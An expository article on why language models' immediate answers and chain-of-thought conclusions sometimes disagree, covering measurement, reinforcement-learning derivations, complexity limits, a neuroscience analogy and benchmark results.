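# Disagreement between immediate answers and chain-of-thought conclusions in language models

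## What a direct answer, a reasoned answer and a disagreement between them are

A language model can answer a question immediately, or it can write out some reasoning first and then answer. The two answers are usually the same, but sometimes they differ. The answer can also change during the reasoning, and occasionally the model states a final answer that differs from the conclusion of its written reasoning.

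A mismatch between a model's direct and reasoned answers has two possible readings. On the two-modes reading, direct and reasoned answering are separately trained dispositions that can compete for the same output. On the one-policy reading, the model has a single policy, which is the probability distribution over outputs that its weights define for a given input. Its answers differ only because it has different text and computation to condition on. Choosing between these readings requires care about what a model does when it answers and what counts as a disagreement.

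### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random in proportion to its probability (sampling), appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. Each run uses the same fixed stack of layers, so a hard question gets no more layers than an easy one before the model produces the first token of its response.

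A direct answer is the answer a model gives without writing any reasoning first. A chain of thought is step-by-step text that the model writes before its final answer. One instance of this text is called a reasoning trace, and the answer that follows it is called the reasoned answer. Writing a trace lets the network run many more times before it answers, and each run can use the results of earlier steps in the trace.

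The technique got its name from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few solved problems before the question, eight for most of their arithmetic tests. The ordinary prompts gave only the answer to each solved problem, while the new ones also showed the working. In one of their illustrations, the model's direct and reasoned answers disagree. A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. With the ordinary prompt, the model answered 27. With the worked examples, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

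On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Only models with around 100 billion parameters or more improved. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than when they answered directly. On the easiest problems, which need a single step, the gain was tiny or negative.

Chain of thought could help because of what the text says or because writing it gives the network extra runs before the answer. To separate the two, Wei and colleagues had two models, LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B, write a row of dots before the answer instead of reasoning. Accuracy stayed about the same as with direct answers, and putting the chain of thought after the answer did no better. In those two models, the improvement came from the content of the text before the answer. The dots test is weaker than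 it looks, since a model that hasn't been trained to use dots might fail to exploit extra runs that a trained model could use. Much later, Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, found a similar result after giving eight open vision-language models (models that take images as well as text) neutral filler as long as their usual reasoning. With the filler in a closed turn of its own, accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of direct answering.

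The apples example is also a useful baseline for the larger question. Wei and colleagues did no training, so the weights were identical in both conditions and only the prompt differed. The one-policy reading therefore easily explains that disagreement.

### Reasoning models, hybrid models and the settings on today's products

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought before answering. In OpenAI's products, these chains run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and customers pay for them but do not see them.

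A hybrid model can answer directly or reason first. In think mode it writes its reasoning in a marked-off block before the answer, and in no-think mode it leaves the block empty. Developers typically build the switch by adding a control token to the prompt and fine-tuning the model on examples of both behaviours, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*. The two-modes reading has some basis for these models, because their training data contain two kinds of response under two labels.

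Turning off a hybrid model's think mode doesn't always stop it from reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open hybrid model, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians. It got 63% right in think mode, using about 11,400 tokens per answer, and 24% in no-think mode, using about 4,100. Across three Qwen3 sizes and three benchmarks, a second model acting as judge found reasoning in the visible output of 92 to 100% of no-think responses. The prompt may account for some of this, since the example the researchers print asks the model to reason step by step. An experiment that treats no-think answers as direct answers can therefore end up comparing long reasoning with short reasoning.

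Commercial products now mostly let users adjust how much a model reasons before it answers. In ChatGPT as of November 2026, subscribers who pick GPT-6 can use a slider to choose Instant, Medium, High or Extra High. All four settings use the same model, GPT-6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. (A further setting, Pro, uses a different model.) OpenAI says that on the Plus and Pro plans, Instant does not switch to a higher level for a complex request, even if the user types "think harder". Business workspaces have a setting that lets ChatGPT add thinking automatically while Instant is selected. A user can therefore put one question to the same model at two settings and compare the answers, though the model may still write some reasoning tokens on Instant.

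Software developers have more settings to choose from. OpenAI's effort levels run from "none" to "max", depending on the model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists "none" as available for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not for GPT-6 Astra, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject it. Similarly, Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* lists thinking as always on for Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and a request to disable it returns an error.

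The third arrangement is automatic choice. In the scheme described in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model decides for each request whether to produce a thinking block and how long to make it, and the effort level only influences that choice. Gemini 4 Argon offers low, medium and high settings, but Google Cloud's *Thinking* warns that a model may answer some requests without thinking whatever the setting.

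Outside researchers cannot request a direct answer from several of the strongest current models, and from some they cannot guarantee a reasoned one. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025), a study of tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, already had to use different methods for different models. It switched thinking off in Claude models and inserted an empty reasoning block in open models such as DeepSeek R1. It found no way to switch reasoning off in OpenAI's o-series, so it compared low, medium and high effort. Most clean comparisons of direct and reasoned answers therefore come from open models, which are usually smaller than the products people use.

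### Four disagreements

People use "the model disagreed with itself" for at least four different observations.

To compare a direct answer with a reasoned answer, a researcher asks the model the same question twice, once without reasoning and once with it. For multiple-choice questions, Zhang appends the words "Answer: (" immediately after the question and records the option letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. Zhang then lets the model write its reasoning, appends the same words, and records the letter again. The only difference between the two measurements is the reasoning between the question and the appended words.

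A model's early answer can disagree with its final answer within a single trace. Researchers measure this by interrupting the trace at intervals and forcing an answer each time. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports about three short-lived flips per trace on multiple-choice and numeric questions, where the forced answer changes and soon changes back. It is much rarer for a model to give a correct answer when interrupted and then end on a wrong one. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), a small model wrote eight traces for each of 367 mathematics problems, and this happened in 100 of the 2,936 traces (3.4%). That rate varies between 1% and 4% depending on the definition of the final answer and the sampling temperature, and more frequent interruptions also change the count.

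*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that in 54 of 80 cases (67.5%) where a longer reasoning budget turned a right answer wrong, the model had explicitly abandoned the correct result. In one case, it had counted 220 by 4,000 tokens, then raised the possibility that it had overcounted and settled on 198. Because all 80 cases were selected as failures, the 67.5% doesn't measure how often such failures happen.

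A model's reasoning trace can end at one answer while the model states another. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) studied reasoning models under adversarial pressure to change their answers. When the stated answer first flipped, the trace was still correct in about half of the cases. A related behavior is answer thrashing, Anthropic's name for episodes in which a model works out one answer but repeatedly gives another, and writes that it is doing so. To measure such contradictions, a person or another model has to judge what the trace concluded, which is easier for a sum than for a page of argument.

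One kind of disagreement is between the answer that can be read from a model's activations and the answer the model states. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it runs, and a linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from them. Zhang's models sometimes wrote that one shape was in front of another when the image showed the reverse, yet a probe on the middle layers still recovered the true order at the word that stated the relation. A probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it when picking the next word.

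These four kinds of disagreement do not always occur together in practice. A model whose direct answer is right can reason to a wrong answer in a consistent trace, which is a disagreement in the first sense but not the third. A model can also change its answer three times within a trace and end with the one it would have given directly. Evidence about one kind therefore applies to another only if there is an argument connecting them.

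### Why accuracy conceals changed answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions both ways, with these (invented) results:

| | Reasoned answer right | Reasoned answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct answer right** | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| **Direct answer wrong** | 140 | 160 | 300 |
| **Total** | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

Reasoning raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, a net gain of 80 questions. But correctness changed on 200 questions, 140 from wrong to right and 60 from right to wrong. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) calls the 140 "deliberative success" and the 60 "intuitive leap".

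A reader cannot work this out from the accuracy scores alone. Scores of 70% and 78% are compatible with as few as 80 changed questions, if reasoning only ever helps, and with as many as 520, if it corrects all 300 direct errors and makes 220 right answers wrong. Finding the actual number requires the paired table. The table also shows that someone who always knew which of the two answers to trust would score 84%.

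Even the table can undercount disagreements. Both answers are wrong on the 160 questions in the bottom right cell, but unless there are only two possible answers, some of these questions may have two different wrong answers. The direct and reasoned answers therefore differ on at least 200 questions and possibly as many as 360.

### Separating disagreement from sampling noise

The count can also overstate how often reasoning changes an answer. Models usually sample their answers. Gema and colleagues, for example, ran Claude and OpenAI models at a temperature of 1.0 and open models at 0.6. A model run this way will sometimes give different answers to the same question in the same mode, so some of the 200 changes in the table would have happened without a change of mode.

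The fix is to measure how much each mode disagrees with itself and subtract that. For one question, let p(y) be the probability that the direct answer is y, and q(y) the probability that the reasoned answer is y, averaged over all the traces the model might write. Draw one answer from each mode. They match with probability Σ p(y)q(y), summing over all possible answers, so

disagreement across modes = 1 − Σ p(y)q(y).

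Two direct answers differ from each other with probability 1 − Σ p(y)², and two reasoned answers with probability 1 − Σ q(y)². The average of these is the noise floor:

disagreement within modes = 1 − ½ Σ [p(y)² + q(y)²].

Subtract the second line from the first. The ones cancel, and what remains is a square:

excess disagreement = ½ Σ [p(y) − q(y)]².

Excess disagreement is the disagreement rate between the two modes minus the average rate within each mode. It is zero when the modes have the same answer distribution, and one when each mode always gives the same answer but the two answers differ. Suppose a question has two possible answers, with probabilities p = (0.6, 0.4) in the direct mode and q = (0.9, 0.1) in the reasoned mode. A direct answer and a reasoned answer differ with probability 1 − (0.54 + 0.04) = 0.42. Two direct answers differ with probability 0.48 and two reasoned answers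 with probability 0.18, which averages to 0.33. The excess is 0.42 − 0.33 = 0.09, so more than three quarters of the disagreement expected from asking once in each mode is random variation within the modes.

The measure comes from *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026), which does not study reasoning modes. Ning and Li took a question-answering system that searches a collection of web documents, enlarged the collection, and checked whether the system's answers changed. On 400 questions, answers before and after differed in meaning 21.1% of the time. Repeated answers from an unchanged system differed 10.9% of the time, which leaves an excess of 10.25 points, while accuracy shifted by only 1.5 points. When they instead counted any difference in wording as a different answer, raw disagreement rose to 81% and the excess fell to 6.4 points. The same calculation can compare direct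 and reasoned answers because it needs only two answer distributions for each question. However, it requires at least two samples from each mode, so a study with one sample from each cannot separate the excess from the noise.

Greedy decoding removes the random draw but introduces its own distortion. It can exaggerate a tiny difference between the modes. If p = (0.51, 0.49) and q = (0.49, 0.51), the two greedy answers contradict each other, although the excess is 0.0004 and the modes are nearly identical. Greedy decoding can also hide a larger difference. In the earlier example, with p = (0.6, 0.4) and q = (0.9, 0.1), the greedy answer is the same in both modes, so the comparison misses that reasoning has made the model more consistent in giving it.

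A large excess shows that p and q differ, but they should sometimes differ under either reading. A model that reliably answered 27 to the cafeteria question directly, and 9 after working through it, would have an excess of 1 on that question, the maximum, even if no one had trained a second mode into it.

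## What training on one reward requires of the two kinds of answer

Wei and colleagues got two different answers to the cafeteria question without changing any weights. Reasoning models are a harder case because reinforcement learning changes their weights. The model attempts a question many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The simplest score is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer matches the label, the answer listed as correct in the training data. A short derivation shows whether this reward pulls the direct and reasoned answers together, pushes them apart, or puts no constraint on the direct answer.

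### The objective and its gradient

Call the question x, the trace z and the answer y, and write π for the policy. The reward R(x, y) is 1 if y matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The model draws a trace from π(z | x) and then an answer from π(y | x, z). Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, split the response in the same way. The average reward is

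J = Σ π(z | x) π(y | x, z) R(x, y),

summing over all possible traces and answers. To raise J, the training software needs its gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest. The reward itself doesn't depend on the weights, so only the two probabilities matter. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so

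∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ( ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, z) ) ],

where E is the average over the model's own attempts. Whenever an attempt earns the reward, the update makes its trace more likely, and also makes its answer more likely after that trace.

The direct-answer distribution is p(y) = π(y | x, ∅), where ∅ is an empty trace. The reasoned-answer distribution is q(y) = Σ π(z | x) π(y | x, z), summed over traces z. The objective is therefore J = Σ q(y) R(x, y), which does not include p. A model that answers 27 to the cafeteria question directly but 9 after reasoning gets the same reward as a model that answers 9 both ways. The one exception is a policy that sometimes leaves its trace empty during training, since those attempts do train the direct answer.

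*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) treats the trace as a hidden variable and writes the probability of the right answer as π(a\* | x). This is q, the average over all traces, but the notation can be mistaken for the probability of a direct answer.

The objective also has no term for whether the answer follows from the trace. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a trace that ends with a total of 7 apples when the right answer is 6. If the model writes 6 anyway, it gets the full reward, and the update makes it more likely to write 6 after a trace that ends in 7. This happens only when the model writes 6 on its own. Zhou and colleagues object to other training methods, which insert the right answer after every trace and reinforce it at full weight, however badly the trace supports it.

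The direct answer can still change, because both answers come from the same weights. A small step of size η along the gradient changes log p(y) by approximately

η ∇ log p(y) · ∇J,

where the dot is an inner product, positive when the two directions broadly agree. If it is positive for the right answer, training on reasoned answers improves the direct answer too. If it is negative, the direct answer gets worse. The objective does not fix the sign. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, use an inner product of this kind to describe how training on one question affects another, and their theorem has to assume that it is positive on average.

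An experiment with small models suggests that outcome rewards don't require a model's final answer to depend on its reasoning trace. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks. They interrupted each trace at successive points and compared the probability of the model's final answer at each point with its probability after the whole trace. The average difference, which they call causal importance, is near zero if the model would have given the same answer with hardly any of the trace. Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and finished below 0.1 on 18.

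On the tasks where the traces mattered least and were too vague for a second model to work out the answer, training the model to answer directly raised accuracy by a similar amount. The causal importance of the traces increased reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. So the direct and reasoned answers probably ended up similar on many tasks, though the training didn't reward agreement. These models had no earlier training in writing long traces, and a small amount of supervised training on good traces beforehand raised causal importance substantially. The result therefore shows that an outcome reward permits traces that matter little, but not whether large reasoning models end up producing them.

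### Rewarding direct answers as well

In a hybrid model, developers can reward both modes. *HiPO* (2025), a method for teaching a model when to reason, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0.2 for correct formatting in either mode. Leaving out the formatting points, and giving think mode a weight w between 0 and 1, the objective becomes

J = w Σ q(y) R(x, y) + (1 − w) Σ p(y) R(x, y).

The gradient gains a second part, (1 − w) E[ R(x, y) ∇ log p(y) ], averaged over answers given without a trace. The gradient still has no term for agreement, but it may no longer need one. Suppose exactly one answer to each question earns the reward. J reaches its maximum only if both modes always give that answer, and then p = q and the excess disagreement is zero. Near the maximum, the modes must nearly agree. If each is right 95% of the time, their answers can differ at most 10% of the time, because at least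 one is wrong whenever they differ.

The argument fails if several answers earn the reward. For example, if the prompt asks for a prime number between 10 and 20, a model can output 11 directly and 17 after reasoning and receive the full reward both times. This matters for open-ended questions, where a grader may accept two opposite recommendations as long as each is well argued.

When a question has one right answer, a single reward favors that answer in both modes, so a sufficiently capable and well-trained model should give it in both. Actual models' modes still disagree. *R-4B* (2025) describes a small vision-language model trained by sampling equal numbers of think and no-think responses to each mathematics question and scoring both by the same rule. Over six visual reasoning benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 56.1% to 58.1% in think mode and from 42.0% to 49.9% in no-think mode.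 This narrowed the gap from 14.1 points to 8.2, so think mode must still have been right where no-think mode was wrong on at least 8% of questions, averaged over the benchmarks.

### What one pass through the network cannot compute

Training may not be able to remove all of that gap. A single pass through a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, performs many steps in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) measures this sequential limit by circuit depth, the length of the longest chain of logic gates in the shallowest circuit that does the same computation.

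One example is tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups through a long list of swaps. Someone who writes down the ball's position after each swap needs only to look at the last position and the next swap. A network that answers immediately has to combine the whole list in a fixed number of layers, which is enough for a short list but may not be for a long one.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering, for an input of length n.

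| Tokens before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰, the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using gates that count their inputs |
| About log n | Nothing outside L, the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only as log n |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can solve, such as the cups, and possibly more |
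| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The first row comes from earlier work. The second row is an upper bound, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete reasoning problem where so few extra tokens would help. With about n² tokens, a transformer can decide whether a directed graph has a path between two points. A single pass probably cannot do this for graphs of every size.

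The "probably" is necessary because the separations rest on unproven conjectures. If TC⁰ turned out to equal NC¹, a class that contains it, the argument that one pass cannot handle the cups would fail, though few complexity theorists expect that. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) lists evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving linear equations modulo a prime among the problems that need intermediate tokens, under the same kind of assumption. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a tighter limit for networks that store each value in a fixed number of bits, and shows that T steps of reasoning are enough to imitate any circuit with T gates. In its experiments, chain of thought greatly raised accuracy, especially in networks with few layers, on tasks that included combining long lists of permutations, which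 is essentially the cups problem. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results as of August 2026 still placed transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

These theorems concern a fixed network as inputs grow without limit, so they do not imply that a particular model will fail on a particular exam question. A big enough network could memorise every answer in a finite test. The theorems also show that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. The proofs of what chain of thought can do use a simplified form of attention and a slightly altered network.

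Limited serial computation can explain why reasoning corrects a wrong direct answer, but not why it sometimes replaces a right direct answer with a wrong one. Extra tokens never take away an ability in principle, since a model could ignore its trace and give its direct answer.

### What training leaves unfinished

Even when a single pass is enough to answer a question, the model may never learn from the reward to answer it directly. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares several attempts at the same question by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If every attempt fails, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If direct answers are right 1% of the time, the probability of at least one right answer in eight attempts is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. On a hard question, the model may therefore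 learn quickly in think mode but learn almost nothing in no-think mode from the same reward.

Letting the model choose its own mode can make this worse. *Thinkless* (2025) warns that if the choice shifts too quickly towards long responses, the model may stop producing short ones before exploring what they could achieve. It therefore separates the update for choosing a mode from the update for improving the answer. *R-4B* reports a similar pattern with ordinary GRPO, where correct no-think responses rose at first, then fell and stayed low.

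Shared weights are another obstacle. The inner product between the two modes' gradients can be negative, in which case an update that helps one mode may hurt the other. Experiments on hybrid models have looked for this interference directly. A larger network might have enough capacity to avoid the conflict, but the objective doesn't guarantee that it will.

The reward constrains p and q only on the questions it scores. A model could earn full reward on all of those in both modes and still give two different answers to a question unlike any in the training set, because the direct answer and the trace may generalise from different features of the training questions. More training on the same questions may not remove this disagreement.

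### A wrong label, worked through

The reward may also be wrong. Consider an invented example. A mathematics problem has the correct answer 24, but its label is 48. The model writes a sound trace that reaches 24, and then has to state an answer. Suppose the trace supports 24 with strength a = 4, and a learned link leads straight from the wording of the problem to 48 with strength b. If these are the only two candidates and the strengths are on a log-odds scale, the chance of writing 48 is the logistic function of b minus a:

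s = 1 / (1 + e^(a − b)).

The model writes 48 about 1.8% of the time at b = 0, 50% at b = 4, and 88% at b = 6. Without a trace, nothing would support 24, and the direct answer at b = 4 would be 48 about 98% of the time.

Because the label is 48, the expected reward is s, and its slope with respect to b is s(1 − s). This slope is 0.018 at the start, 0.25 at b = 4 and 0.10 at b = 6, so the link grows slowly at first and fastest when the two influences are balanced. At the start, only 14% of groups of eight attempts contain a 48. But when exactly one appears, GRPO scores it at about +2.6 and each of the seven correct attempts at −0.4. Yang and colleagues call a wrong label "active" if the model can produce that answer and "inactive" if it cannot. They distinguish the two because training on an inactive label wastes attempts without teaching the model the error.

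The same update that raises b also lowers a, because the slope with respect to a is −s(1 − s), and this weakens the trace's influence on the answer. Correctly labelled problems have the opposite effect, since following a sound trace earns reward on them. When a few labels are wrong and many are right, the model therefore seems more likely to learn links specific to the mislabelled problems than a general habit of ignoring traces.

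The reward could instead change the derivation. A trace with an error that led to 48 would support 48 with the same strength of 4. At b = 0, it would earn the reward 98% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a sound trace. In this toy model, training pushes towards the bad derivation as strongly as it pushes on b once the model writes such traces about 2% of the time. Which change grows faster depends largely on what the model already does occasionally. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that outcome rewards favour correct traces as long as traces and answers cohere logically, and notes that training can reinforce incorrect traces when they don't. A wrong label can reinforce incorrect traces even when traces and answers cohere, because an incorrect trace is then more likely to reach the rewarded answer.

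If training changes the derivation, the model is wrong but consistent, but if training raises b, the model reasons to 24 and writes 48. Anthropic has described a real case of a wrong label in the training of a Claude model.

Experiments with deliberately wrong labels mostly measure accuracy and reward, which don't show whether a model learned to produce the wrong answers through bad derivations or by ignoring good ones. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. On mathematics, a Llama model's training reward followed nearly the same curve however many labels were wrong, so it learned to produce the wrong answers almost as fast as the right ones. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong.

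Yang and colleagues found that correct labels can improve accuracy on mislabelled questions for a while. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with half the labels wrong. Early in training, the accuracy of the model's most common answer rose at a similar rate on correctly labelled and mislabelled questions, but the mislabelled ones later fell behind. They attribute this to shared weights. In the illustration, training on other problems first strengthens the derivation of 24, and the link to 48 catches up later, if at all.

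A model's link from problem to answer need not come from the reward. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark from the first 60% of their text, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. This suggests that Qwen had seen many of the problems before. Training the same Qwen model with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, and other model families gained little or got worse. Training on a bad reward may just bring out something the model could already do.

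### Two controllers with one goal

Neuroscience has a precise version of the idea that two responses compete for control. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) models how a brain might choose an action when two systems disagree.

One system, called tree search, works out the consequences of each action step by step. The other, called the cache, stores a single number for each action in each situation, an estimate of how much reward the action will eventually bring. Looking up this number is quick, but it contains no information about what the reward is, so it stays the same when the reward loses its appeal.

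Experiments on rats separate the two. Researchers train hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then make the pellets unappealing, for instance by letting the rats eat their fill beforehand. During the test, the lever delivers no pellets, so the rats cannot learn from new outcomes. Moderately trained rats press much less than rats whose food has kept its value, but extensively trained rats keep pressing. Rats that have learned two actions for two different foods stay sensitive to the change even after extensive training.

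In the model, tree search and the cache each estimate the value of every action and how uncertain that estimate is. For each action, the model uses the less uncertain estimate, and it is more likely to choose actions with higher values. Tree search makes better use of limited experience than the cache does, but each step of the search adds some computational error that the cache avoids. The model therefore uses tree search early in training and later switches to the cache for actions several steps away from the reward, such as the lever press. The simulations reproduced the pattern in the rats, including the effect of having two actions and two foods.

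The two systems in this model have the same goal, but they disagree because they estimate the same quantity by different approximations. Training both modes of a language model on one reward therefore rules out competition between them only in the ideal case, where both modes earn the full reward. The two-system model also predicts that brain activity associated with the losing system should still reflect that system's preferred action while the other system controls behaviour.

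Even in brains, it is uncertain whether the planning and habit systems compete. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a later review, considers arrangements where the planning system trains the habit system and never needs to take control from it, and says that how the brain decides between the two systems needs much more research. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* reports that people planned more as a task became more complex, but relied on stored values when complexity and uncertainty were both high.

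The comparison with language models is loose. A direct answer resembles a cached value because it is quick and depends on past training, and a trace resembles a search. But no one designed a language model with two separate stores, two estimates of uncertainty or a rule for choosing between them. If training produced any of these, researchers would have to find it. The nearest equivalent to spoiling the pellets would be to change a detail in a familiar puzzle so that the correct answer changes, and see whether the direct and reasoned answers both change.

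### What each reading predicts

A model that reasons to one answer and states another may simply have made an error, either because random sampling produced an unlikely token or because the model copied the wrong number from nearby text. This is a third reading, alongside the two-modes and one-policy readings. The three make different predictions about how training one kind of answer affects the other, what influences an answer as the model writes it, and what happens after the model has written that its answer is wrong.

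| | Interference in training | Influences on one answer | After the model notices the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two modes** | Training the direct answer changes the answer stated after a trace, even when the trace still reaches its old conclusion | The direct answer keeps a raised probability after a trace that supports something else | The same wrong answer keeps returning |
| **One policy** | Training on one kind of answer can affect the other, as training on any similar text can | The question and trace both matter, but not through a separately trained response | The model corrects itself, unless the text or its training favours repeating the error |
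| **Plain error** | The error rate does not depend on which direct answers the model has learned | The wrong answer is an unlikely draw or a number from nearby text | A fresh attempt usually succeeds |

The first two rows are harder to separate than they look. In the 24-and-48 illustration, two influences pull in opposite directions within a single policy, π(y | x, z), that takes the question and the trace as inputs. Finding two influences is therefore not enough to establish two modes. A researcher would also have to show that the influence favouring 48 produces the model's direct answer, and that training or steering can change this influence without changing the trace or how strongly the trace affects the answer in general. If weakening the influence removed both the direct answer and the contradictory final answer, the two-modes reading would have good support.

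Interference alone is also weak evidence for the two-modes reading, because any two tasks that share weights can interfere. Stronger evidence would be a more specific effect, such as direct-answer training affecting stated answers more than equally similar training with traces does.

A wrong answer that persists is the clearest evidence against a plain error. At b = 0 in the illustration, the chance of writing 48 in five independent attempts in a row is about two in a billion. At b = 6, if writing "48 is wrong, the answer is 24" raises the trace's support from 4 to 5 but leaves b unchanged, the model still writes 48 on 73% of attempts, and does so five times in a row about one time in five.

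Copying can produce the same result, however. Once 48 has appeared several times, a model that tends to repeat recent text will produce it again, whatever it learned about the problem. Researchers can check by deleting the earlier attempts and keeping the derivation. If the 48s stop, copying was probably the cause. If they continue, something in the weights links the problem to 48, and researchers still have to find out whether that link also produces the direct answer.

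## Experiments that ask the same question with and without reasoning

Most evidence about direct and reasoned answers comes from experiments that don't change the model's weights. Researchers ask the same questions with and without reasoning and compare the scores. They usually publish only the average accuracy in each condition. These averages put bounds on how many answers could have changed, but they don't show which ones did.

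### Where reasoning raises accuracy

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) first reviewed published results. Among 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, they found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. On average, reasoning raised scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (sorting words, for example, or finding the shortest path through a graph), 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.1 with direct answers and 56.8 with chain of thought.

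"To CoT or not to CoT?" tested 14 models on 20 datasets with and without chain-of-thought, using greedy decoding. Chain-of-thought raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. Scores on common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension barely changed.

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that tests both calculation and factual recall across many academic subjects. Sprague and colleagues split its questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with an equals sign in either place accounted for as much as 95% of the total accuracy gain from reasoning. On the other questions, many of which test factual knowledge, accuracy was almost the same with and without reasoning. The split is a little circular, since a question can count as mathematical because the model's response included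 a calculation.

To find out why reasoning helps with mathematics and logic, the researchers had models write a plan, as a Python program or a set of logical formulas. The models then either answered immediately or worked through the plan step by step. In a third condition, an external program ran the plan. Most of the gain came from working through the plan rather than from having one, and the external program usually did better still. So reasoning helps mainly by letting the model carry out steps in sequence, which is consistent with the limits on what a network can compute in one pass.

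All of these results are averages. Sprague and colleagues used the paired answers only once, to test whether the gains on 13 less mathematical datasets could be due to chance. Of the 182 combinations of model and dataset, 59 showed a significant improvement, and 26 of those were on MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU Pro. On the rest, the averages were nearly equal, but the individual answers may have differed. The researchers published every output, so anyone could build a table pairing the answers with and without reasoning.

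### Learning an artificial grammar

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for tasks on which reasoning makes language models perform worse. They adapted six tasks on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they think in words. Reasoning consistently lowered the models' performance on three of the six.

In one of these experiments, the model has to learn an artificial grammar from examples. The researchers generated 100 small diagrams, each with a start, an end and four points in between, joined by arrows labeled with letters. A string is valid if some path along the arrows from start to end spells it out. The model is given 15 valid strings, but not the diagram, and has to decide whether a new string follows the same rules. Each grammar came with 44 new strings, 22 valid and 22 with one letter replaced. That makes 4,400 questions, on which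 guessing would score 50%. One version of the prompt asked for only "Yes" or "No", and the other asked the model to reason first.

| Model | Direct accuracy | Reasoned accuracy | Smallest possible share of changed answers | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | 23.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | 8.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% | 8.8% | 77.0% |
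| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | 1.8% | 66.4% |

Liu and colleagues report only the accuracies. The last two columns are calculated from them, assuming every response was a yes or a no, because a yes-or-no answer changes exactly when its correctness changes. Under that assumption, GPT-4o must have changed its answer on at least 1,000 questions. Given its average accuracies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have changed almost none of its answers or two thirds of them.

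Sampling noise can't explain GPT-4o's drop. The main results use a temperature of zero, and the accuracies at 0.7 were similar, at 87.8% and 63.6%. On a question with two possible answers, the excess disagreement defined earlier is the square of the difference between the modes' chances of being right. Its average over the questions can't be smaller than the square of the average difference. The average excess disagreement at a temperature of 0.7 was therefore at least 0.242², or about 6 percentage points.

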